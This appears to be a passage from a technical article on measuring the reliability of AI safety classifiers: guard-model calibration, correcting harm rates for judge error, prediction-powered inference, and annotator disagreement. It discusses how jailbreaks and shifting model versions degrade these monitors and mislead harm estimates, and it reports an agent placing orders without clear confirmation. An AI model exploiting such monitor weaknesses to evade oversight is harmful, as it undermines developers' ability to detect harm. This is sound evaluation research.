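The classifier mislabelled 1.2% of the pixels from 2020 and 5.7% of those from 2021. Its probabilities deteriorated more than its labels. Bilson and colleagues scored the probabilities with a normalised cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than predicting from how common each class is. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.57 in one year. Guard models also classify conversations that are newer than their training texts, and a developer who watched only the error rate could miss a similar decline in their probabilities.

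The reference labels came from earlier land-cover maps, not a ground survey. The team kept only pixels whose class had stayed the same for three years and had a probability above 95% according to the mapmakers' own classifier. These pixels covered 4.7% of the area and were presumably the easy ones, so the error rate for the whole area is probably higher.

The second classifier detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from the light sensor in a wearable device. The team used more than 100,000 25-second recordings from 134 patients, training a neural network on 110 patients and testing it on the other 24. To include uncertainty about the network's weights, they ran it repeatedly with a different random selection of weights switched off each time, then combined the results. The network misclassified 21% of the test recordings. Its normalised cross-entropy was 0.87, so its probabilities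 were only slightly better than the base rates. The method also left out uncertainty about the choice of network, which Bilson and colleagues note is usual.

In both cases a true class exists apart from the label. A patient either is or is not in atrial fibrillation during those 25 seconds, and a cardiologist can check with an electrocardiogram. Someone can visit a field in Scotland to see what grows there. The five sources of uncertainty all explain why a classifier might miss the true class. None of them covers a class whose boundary is unclear, which metrologists would call definitional uncertainty. Land cover has a mild form of this problem, since some mapping schemes have one class for trees while others separate broad-leaved from coniferous forest. Once a mapmaker has chosen a scheme, a site visit will usually settle which class applies, but there is often no comparable way to check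 whether a text is harmful.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers check a guard model's probabilities against reference labels. They first need to extract the probabilities, because a guard based on a language model only writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes, the model computes a raw score for every word it might produce. Researchers convert the raw scores of the two label words into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw score for "unsafe" is 2.2 higher than the one for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) = 0.90. The guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so with two labels it is never below 0.5.

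The usual measure of probability calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the texts into bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. In each bin *b*, one compares the average confidence with the accuracy, meaning the share of labels that match the reference. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of texts *n* in each bin out of a total of *N*:

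ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|

Suppose a test has 1,000 texts, and 400 of them fall in the confidence bin from 0.9 to 1.0, with an average confidence of 0.96. If 320 of the 400 labels match the reference, the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.16. The bin adds 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 to the ECE, or 6.4 percentage points.

For interpreting a single label, the bin is more useful than the ECE because it gives a correction. When this guard is 96% confident, about 80% of its labels match the reference, with a standard uncertainty from sampling of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The ECE is useful for comparing guards, but nobody can correct a score with it because it merges all the bins into one figure and drops the direction of each gap.

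### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

The largest such comparison for guard models is *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It tested nine open guard models on twelve public datasets. All nine could classify chatbots' responses, and six could also classify users' prompts. The datasets and guards divide harm into different categories, so the team compared only the decision between safe and unsafe. They left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

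The results for prompts show how much the calibration error of one guard depends on the dataset.

| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Lowest on any dataset | Highest on any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0% | 50.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2% | 59.4% |
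| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% | 33.8% |

On responses, the guards' average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Liu and colleagues note that people generally regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and every guard's average was above that. They also plotted the confidence of four guards on one set of prompts, and three of the four made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. They conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident.

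The averages are less informative than the ranges. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another, so a certificate based on the first would badly understate the calibration error on the second. A thermometer's correction also changes with conditions, but its certificate lists them. There is no agreed way to describe the equivalent conditions for a set of prompts, beyond naming the dataset.

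Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, deliberately change the conditions. Liu and colleagues ran the guards on prompts from several automated jailbreak methods and on the responses to them. The guards were generally worse calibrated on the prompts than on the responses. The researchers guess that jailbreaks change the prompts more than the responses. If so, a developer who needs a dependable confidence score should get it from the response, although the chatbot will already have written it by then.

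WildGuard labelled the jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.) Liu and colleagues see this calibration error as a reason to doubt its reliability in real use. Assuming the standard formulas, however, most of the error must be underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. F1 equals 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*), where *h* is the number of harmful prompts flagged and *e* the number of wrong labels, so an F1 of 0.928 means that at most about 13% of the labels were wrong. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong labels, so overconfidence explains at most about 13 of the 34.9 points. An operator who raised the blocking threshold to allow for overconfidence would then make things worse.

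The calibration error also varied with which chatbot wrote the responses. A company that replaces its chatbot would need to recheck the guard's calibration, even if it doesn't change the guard.

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the probabilities without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling worked better for responses. It divides the raw scores by a constant, which makes every prediction less extreme (or more so) without changing any label. Contextual calibration did well for prompts. It runs the guard on an input without content, measures the guard's bias towards one label, and corrects later scores by that amount. It needs no labelled texts, which helps when a new type of attack appears and nobody has labelled any examples. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change labels as well as confidence, because it moves the point at which the guard switches from one label to the other.

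Neither method supplies evidence about how the adjusted guard behaves on a kind of text that was missing from the test.

### General-purpose models as moderators

Many developers now give the guard's job to a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark released in July 2026, tested six such models and four dedicated guards on the same texts, about 200 from each of seven existing safety benchmarks. The original labels marked half of the texts as harmful and half as harmless. Each general-purpose model had to flag or not flag each text and give its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Hu also computed confidence from the raw scores, as Liu and colleagues had.

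All six general-purpose models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The ECE on the combined texts ranged from about 13% for Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. Confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than confidence from raw scores in every case, although a ten-point scale is coarse.

These are small open models, mostly from 2024, and the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. The newest model in the study, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 19% of harmful ones. Hu could not calculate a comparable ECE for it because OpenAI's interface hides the raw scores. Users of such a model have only its stated confidence as a measure of uncertainty.

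A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee accurate labels. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless texts, a difference that is not visible in the combined figure of 37%.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best constant for Gemma-2-9B was 6.2, which turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.68. Hu fitted each constant on half of the combined texts and tested it on the other half, which contained the same mixture of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' results varied widely between datasets, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar texts.

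For some purposes the exact probabilities matter less than their order. A platform might send the texts with the lowest confidence to human reviewers and use the model's labels for the rest. When Hu removed the less confident half of the texts, the average error rate on the remaining half fell from 26% to 15%. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%. Temperature scaling does not affect these results because it leaves the order unchanged. A platform that only wants to choose texts for review can therefore ignore the ECE and check whether the mistakes are concentrated among the low-confidence labels.

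The four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. They were also better calibrated on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, with an average ECE of 13% against 20.5%. Two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful texts. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm and allows many of the texts it missed, so whether those count as errors depends on which policy defines "harmful".

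Small changes in the instructions also affected the general-purpose models. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, the model switched from mainly over-flagging to mainly under-flagging, or the reverse. The text and the policy were the same, so the switch is a fault of the instrument, and a single confidence score does not reveal it.

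### What a calibrated 0.9 asserts

Suppose a guard has passed these checks and gives a message a calibrated probability of 0.9 of being harmful. This means that, among texts like those in the calibration set, about 90% of those with a score near 0.9 had the reference label "harmful". The probability describes a group of texts under one set of labels, so applying it to a new message assumes that the message resembles that group.

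The share of harmful texts in the calibration set is part of that assumption. Half of the texts in *Safety-Flag* were harmful, while on a public chatbot it might be one message in a hundred. A probability of 0.9 on the balanced set corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same as before, an operator has to multiply those odds by 1/99, so the same score now corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The operator can make this correction if someone has estimated how common harmful messages are.

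The calibration set may also lack difficult cases. One of the benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* comes with human ratings of toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out every text rated 3. This is a reasonable way to get clear reference labels, but it removes borderline texts, where a guard's confidence matters most, so the set can't be used to test confidence on them.

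The seven benchmarks also have different policies on what counts as unsafe. Under one of them, the texts to flag are descriptions of immoral actions, whether or not anyone could use them to do harm. Hu deliberately kept these differences and reported the benchmarks both separately and together. To check the conversion of the labels into "flag" and "do not flag", Hu had two recent models, gpt-5.5 and claude-opus-4-8, relabel 150 texts under the original policies. Their agreement with the converted labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the labels follow from the policies fairly reliably, though the check was not meant to determine which policy is right.

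Suppose a guard gives 100 texts a score of 0.9. Annotators label 90 of them harmful under a policy that forbids all information about drug doses, but only 60 under a policy that allows factual information about doses. The calibrated probability for a new text with that score is 0.9 under the first policy and 0.6 under the second, and both are correct. If two heart monitors gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for atrial fibrillation in the same 25 seconds, a cardiologist could find out whether the patient was in atrial fibrillation, but examining the text further would not decide between the policies. Even under a single policy, 0.9 can describe either a clear violation that the guard may have misread or a text on which one annotator in ten would disagree.

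A more complete statement for a single label from the guard in the worked bin could read: "Unsafe under version 3 of the policy; confidence 0.96; on 400 calibration texts with confidence above 0.9, 80 ± 4% of labels matched the reference (coverage factor 2); half of the calibration texts were harmful." The ±4% covers only sampling uncertainty. To estimate definitional uncertainty, a developer could have annotators label the calibration texts under several published policies and calibrate the guard to each. If the probabilities for a message were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3, most of the doubt about its label would come from the choice of policy, and a better guard model would not remove it.

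## A harm rate corrected for classifier error

A harm rate, unlike a single label, is a number, so the GUM's arithmetic applies to it. Suppose a chatbot answers 2,000 test prompts and a judge flags 240 of the responses (12%) as harmful. Suppose also that everyone accepts the written policy defining "harmful" and that careful annotators apply it without mistakes. Even then, the 12% includes false alarms and omits harmful responses the judge missed, so it is not the harm rate. A developer who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can correct the figure and state its uncertainty.

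### From the flag rate to the harm rate

Let θ be the share of responses that really are harmful, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge flags a share *q*₁ of the harmful responses and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the harmless ones, so the expected flag rate *p* is:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀). The bracket that multiplies θ is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives the correction:

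θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lowering the threshold on the first calibration set raised the flag rate from 17% to 36%, but the formula gives the annotators' harm rate of 10% at both thresholds when it uses the error rates for each.

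To measure the judge's error rates, the developer collects 200 responses that annotators labelled harmful and 400 that they labelled harmless. The judge flags 170 of the harmful ones and passes 380 of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.85, its specificity 0.95 and its J 0.80. The corrected harm rate is:

θ = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%

This means about 175 of the 2,000 responses were harmful. The judge flagged about 149 of them, missed 26, and also flagged 91 harmless responses.

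The raw rate is too high when harm is rare and too low when it is common. The two kinds of error cancel at θ = (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 25% for this judge. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that looks for security vulnerabilities in "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.825 and a specificity of 0.942, so its errors also cancel at about 25%. The estimated share of vulnerable skills was close to that point, so the correction only changed it from 26.1% to 26.5%.

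When harm is rare, false alarms matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies, using a language model to label a sample every day. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its flags are false. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected rate, and corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, the measured rate is 12% and the false positive rate is 5%, well above the threshold of about 1.2%, so the correction is needed.

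### The uncertainty budget

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. To combine their uncertainties, the GUM multiplies each one by the amount the result changes per unit change in that input. Differentiating the formula gives 1/J for the flag rate, (1 − θ)/J for the specificity and −θ/J for the sensitivity. The three estimates come from separate sets of texts, so their sampling errors are independent and the squares add up:

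Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of responses in the test, *m*₀ the number of harmless calibration texts and *m*₁ the number of harmful ones.

| Source | Basis for the figure | Standard uncertainty in θ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 400 harmless texts | 1.24 points | 63% |
| Flag rate | 2,000 test responses | 0.91 points | 34% |
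| Sensitivity | 200 harmful texts | 0.28 points | 3% |
| Combined | Root sum of squares | 1.56 points | 100% |

With a coverage factor of 2, the corrected harm rate is 8.75% ± 3.1 points. The uncorrected rate would be 12%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.7 points from sampling alone. It looks about twice as precise, but it is 3.25 points above the corrected rate, more than four times its standard uncertainty.

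Specificity contributes the most to the combined uncertainty because more than nine tenths of the responses are harmless, so a small error in the estimated false positive rate affects many of them. Running the judge on 18,000 more responses would reduce the combined uncertainty to 1.31 points. Labelling 400 more harmless texts would reduce it to 1.29 points, while labelling 200 more harmful ones would reduce it only to 1.55.

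*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this calculation for any evaluation that uses a language model as judge. It also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmless and harmful texts. When both error rates are small, the best ratio of harmless to harmful texts is roughly (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)), which is 4.2 in this example. Labelling 485 harmless and 115 harmful texts, instead of 400 and 200, would reduce the uncertainty from 1.56 to 1.49 points.

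For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count before calculating the interval. Their 95% interval for the worked example runs from 5.5% to 11.7%, close to the simpler interval. They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates.

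A small correction can still have a large uncertainty. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the correction was only 0.4 points, but the error rates came from 63 vulnerable and 137 harmless skills. By the formula above, these sample sizes alone give a standard uncertainty of about 2.5 points.

All these figures cover only sampling error. An unclear definition of "harmful" and mistakes in the reference labels would each add more uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when annotators make mistakes, the measured sensitivity is the judge's agreement with the annotators, not with the truth.

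### Would human labels alone be better?

The developer paid for 600 labels to correct the judge. If annotators had instead labelled 600 randomly chosen test responses, the developer could have estimated the harm rate without the judge, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.0875 × 0.9125 / 600), or 1.15 points. The corrected judge's uncertainty is 1.56 points, and it would still be 1.17 points with unlimited test responses and the best division of labels. The calibration set is also hard to assemble, because at a harm rate of 8.75%, annotators would have to read about 2,300 random responses to find 200 harmful ones.

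Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, assuming that the judge can score unlimited responses. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 0.95 the range widens to between 6% and 94%, and below about 0.85 the judge is never more precise. They also checked seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and human labels alone were more precise than all seven. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

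This is awkward for safety testing, where harm rates are often low. A judge can still be worth using if the developer combines its output with the labels more efficiently or reuses the same error rates for many tests.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines judge and labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Annotators label a random sample of the responses under test, and the developer uses the sample to find out how far the judge's flag rate is from the harm rate. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

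θ = harm rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the other responses − flag rate in labelled sample)

Suppose annotators label 600 random responses and find 50 harmful, or 8.3%. The judge flags 66 of the same 600, or 11%, and 12% of 2,000 unlabelled responses. The labelled sample therefore probably contains slightly less harm than the rest, so the estimate should go up a little. The developer multiplies the 1-point difference between the judge's two rates by λ, which is chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. Here λ is 0.47, so the estimate is 8.3% + 0.47 × 1 point, or 8.8%.

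Setting λ to 1 gives the original PPI estimate, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. If the judge is uninformative, the best λ is close to 0, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator lacks this safeguard. It divides by J, so its uncertainty grows without bound as J approaches zero. The table compares the methods for the judge in the worked example, with 600 randomly chosen responses labeled by humans and 2,000 other responses.

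| Method | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.50 points |
| Original PPI | 1.22 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.15 points |
| PPI++ | 0.91 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that with only two classes, no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

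They then compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had between 400 and 500 votes, a tenth of which they treated as labelled. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Since a win rate must lie between 0 and 100%, an interval 76 points wide is almost uninformative. The intervals around the raw rates were narrow, but for several combinations of judge and model they never contained the true rate.

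PPI++ needs enough labels to estimate λ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that requires at least 15 labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with the human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the worked example has a squared correlation of 0.48.

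A real safety judge falls between Arawjo's two limits. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests one on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations in which experts marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was a security risk. The judge labelled 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts marked 52.5% as risky. The correlation between the judge's labels and the experts' was 0.59, or 0.35 when squared.

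The labelled texts must be a random sample of the responses under test. The original calibration set of 200 harmful and 400 harmless texts isn't one, because a third of it is harmful. With that set and the same λ of 0.47, PPI++ would give a harm rate of 24%. The original PPI would give 13.7%, which is further from 8.75% than the raw rate was.

Rogan–Gladen works with such a set because it uses only the judge's accuracy on harmful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, and the mixture doesn't affect either. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate in the test was 50%, while the rate in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ works with a calibration set from elsewhere only if λ is set to 1/J, which turns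 it into Rogan–Gladen. With λ = 1/0.80 = 1.25, the original calibration set gives 8.75% again.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

A developer that releases new versions of a model often can save work by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them. For each new version, it then only has to run the judge again. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on every model's responses.

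Fiedler tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The benchmark is unrelated to safety, but its answers are known, so each method's error can be calculated. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. For the borrowed correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models. This imitates the situation of a company that has labels for its current model but none for its new one.

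On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so the true difference was +4.8 points.

| Biology questions | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Difference from raw counts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
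| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The raw counts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with borrowed error rates made the mistake about two to three times as large. With Mistral Large as judge, the 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was better. When two models share error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, which here is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points. The correction therefore enlarges any raw difference, including one caused by the judge's own errors.

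Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference by a factor of about three. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09), and no correction can compensate for that.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with intervals for both. Both would have shown a problem here. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval for J on Gemma 3's answers included zero, and ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. But a ΔJ interval that includes zero does not guarantee an accurate correction. On the mathematics questions, the ΔJ interval included zero for both judges. The true difference was 0.3 points in Gemma 3's favour, but with borrowed error rates and Mistral Large as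 judge, the estimate was −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

For harm rates, ΔJ can miss a serious problem altogether. Suppose a new version of the chatbot has the same true harm rate as the old one, 8.75%, but writes in a style that sets off the judge more easily. On its responses the judge's sensitivity is 0.88 and its specificity 0.92. J is still 0.80, so ΔJ is exactly zero. The judge now flags 15% of the responses, and the old error rates turn this into a harm rate of 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%. The developer would report an increase of almost 4 points that did not happen. Fiedler's formula for the bias explains why:

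bias = [θ Δ*q*₁ − (1 − θ) Δ*q*₀] / J

At low harm rates, the bias comes almost entirely from the change in specificity, Δ*q*₀, so checking specificity separately for each version would be more useful than checking ΔJ.

Judges' error rates on one model were also unreliable for another in a study of coding agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions whose code could be checked by running tests. Applying the judges' error rates on the old version to the new one raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more of the failed solutions when a more capable agent had written them. If safety judges behave similarly, their error rates will change as models improve, and those rates can also differ between models under attack.

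The safest remedy is to label some responses from every model. Pinterest similarly sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, so that the error rates come from current content. Where new labels are too expensive, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes correcting only if the calibration set covers the new outputs and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. For example, if a developer knows only that the specificity on a new model is between 0.92 and 0.97, a flag rate of 12% corresponds to a harm rate between 5.2% and 11.0%, before any sampling error.

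*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, is more cautious. It reports uncorrected rates as its main results and lists the Rogan–Gladen values beside them to show how much the judge's errors could matter. That makes sense when the error rates come from a small pilot, but readers who look only at the main results will see rates that are too high, because the judge flags too much.

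### A classifier that flags nothing

A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of responses even when none are harmful. If it flagged only 4% of the 2,000 responses, the corrected harm rate would be −1.25%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero in such cases. Reporting a harm rate of zero would still be wrong, because the standard uncertainty is about 1.5 points and the data are compatible with any harm rate up to about 1.7%.

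The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic judge, meant to flag conversations that went wrong, flagged none in one batch of 100. A human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in the same batch, such as orders placed without a clear confirmation. When *p* is 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is *q*₀ − 1, which is never positive. The corrected rate for any judge better than chance is therefore zero or below, however many defects the judge misses.

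The title refers to a rough estimate, pooled over several batches, that the check caught about 18% of the recurring problems. It caught none in the batch without flags, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge also scored the conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the check. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all of them.

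Zhang and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate without human labels. This is right for their check, since its sensitivity may have been zero, but it would be too strong for a classifier known to have a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms. With that classifier, zero flags in 100 conversations would give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the flag rate, and therefore 3% / 0.2 = 15% on the true rate. A developer who reported "0% harmful" on that evidence could have a system that gives a harmful response in one conversation out of seven.

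## Harm labels on which people disagree

The corrected harm rate of 8.75% relied on careful annotators who gave every response its correct label. Real annotators often label the same response differently, so a developer has to decide whose labels count as the reference. The judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on that decision.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents an early safety dataset that keeps every annotator's label. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, based in the United States, labelled every conversation. The team dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 labels per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe"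 and 6% "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert label was "unsafe" on 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd's was on 4%, so the share of unsafe conversations is 26 points higher by the expert labels. A classifier that matched the expert labels perfectly would be only 66% accurate against the crowd's majority.

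People can agree much more closely when they apply the same written policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, to nine sets of chatbot responses. They were unanimous on 87.7% of the responses on average, but on only 64% in the most difficult set. This isn't a controlled comparison with DICES, since the texts differ and three people are far more likely to all agree than 104. The agreement also doesn't show that the policy is good.

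### Slips, unclear instructions and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement, because each needs a different remedy.

Some annotators misunderstand the task or make a slip. For example, they label a chatbot's response as unsafe because the user's request was, even though they were told to judge only the response. Such texts have a correct label, so these mistakes are ordinary measurement error. If each of three annotators slips independently on 5% of texts, their majority label is wrong on only about 0.7%. A majority vote does not correct a misunderstanding that all the annotators share, but training them better can.

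Annotators sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language" does not specify whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson, so two annotators can both follow the instructions and give different labels. Hiring more annotators would show how evenly they split, but only a clearer policy would resolve the question.

Competent people who understand the policy the same way can still disagree about what is harmful. More training and clearer wording won't necessarily make them agree, so someone has to decide how to take their views into account. It is often hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from unclear wording or different values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making it more precise requires favouring someone's understanding of those words.

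The labels alone do not show why annotators disagree, and annotators' explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. They compiled a list of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and used software to mark which ones appear in each text, about ten on average. For each annotator, they estimated how much each concept counts towards "unsafe", or which combinations of concepts trigger that label. If one annotator's rule counts quoted slurs as unsafe and another's does not, the policy may need a sentence about quotation.

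The fitted rules predicted language models' labels with more than 80% accuracy. The team used them on DICES to look for misread instructions and for differences in priorities between demographic groups. Because the concepts record only what a text mentions, the rules could miss a disagreement over something like irony.

Newer work has looked for such group differences across several datasets. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand records and found only eight datasets, including DICES, that report both raters' demographics and where they come from. For ratings on a scale, their basic model is:

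rating = average + rater's severity + item's severity + remaining error

Adding the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, improved the model in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. Age, gender and ethnicity had a similarly small effect. Most of the variation in severity is therefore between individuals within these groups, so balancing a panel by country would not remove it.

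### From "hate speech" to a number

These disagreements can arise at different stages. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates the stages with a four-level scheme adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The table applies the scheme to hate speech.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | Insults, slurs, threats, calls for exclusion |
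| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Text that promotes violence against a social group |
| Instrument | The procedures that produce labels | Annotation guidelines, a trained classifier, a threshold |
| Measurements | The results | 3% of comments labelled as hate speech |

The main choice of definition comes between the first two levels. In an earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) contrast defining hate speech as speech that promotes violence with defining it as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A comment that an ethnic minority should lose the right to vote fits the second definition but not necessarily the first. Two annotators using different definitions could label it differently without either making a mistake.

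Building the instrument involves further choices. Linguists, members of the targeted groups and crowdworkers may recognise different things as demeaning, and the rule for combining their labels also affects the result. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers for two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, received only a broad definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

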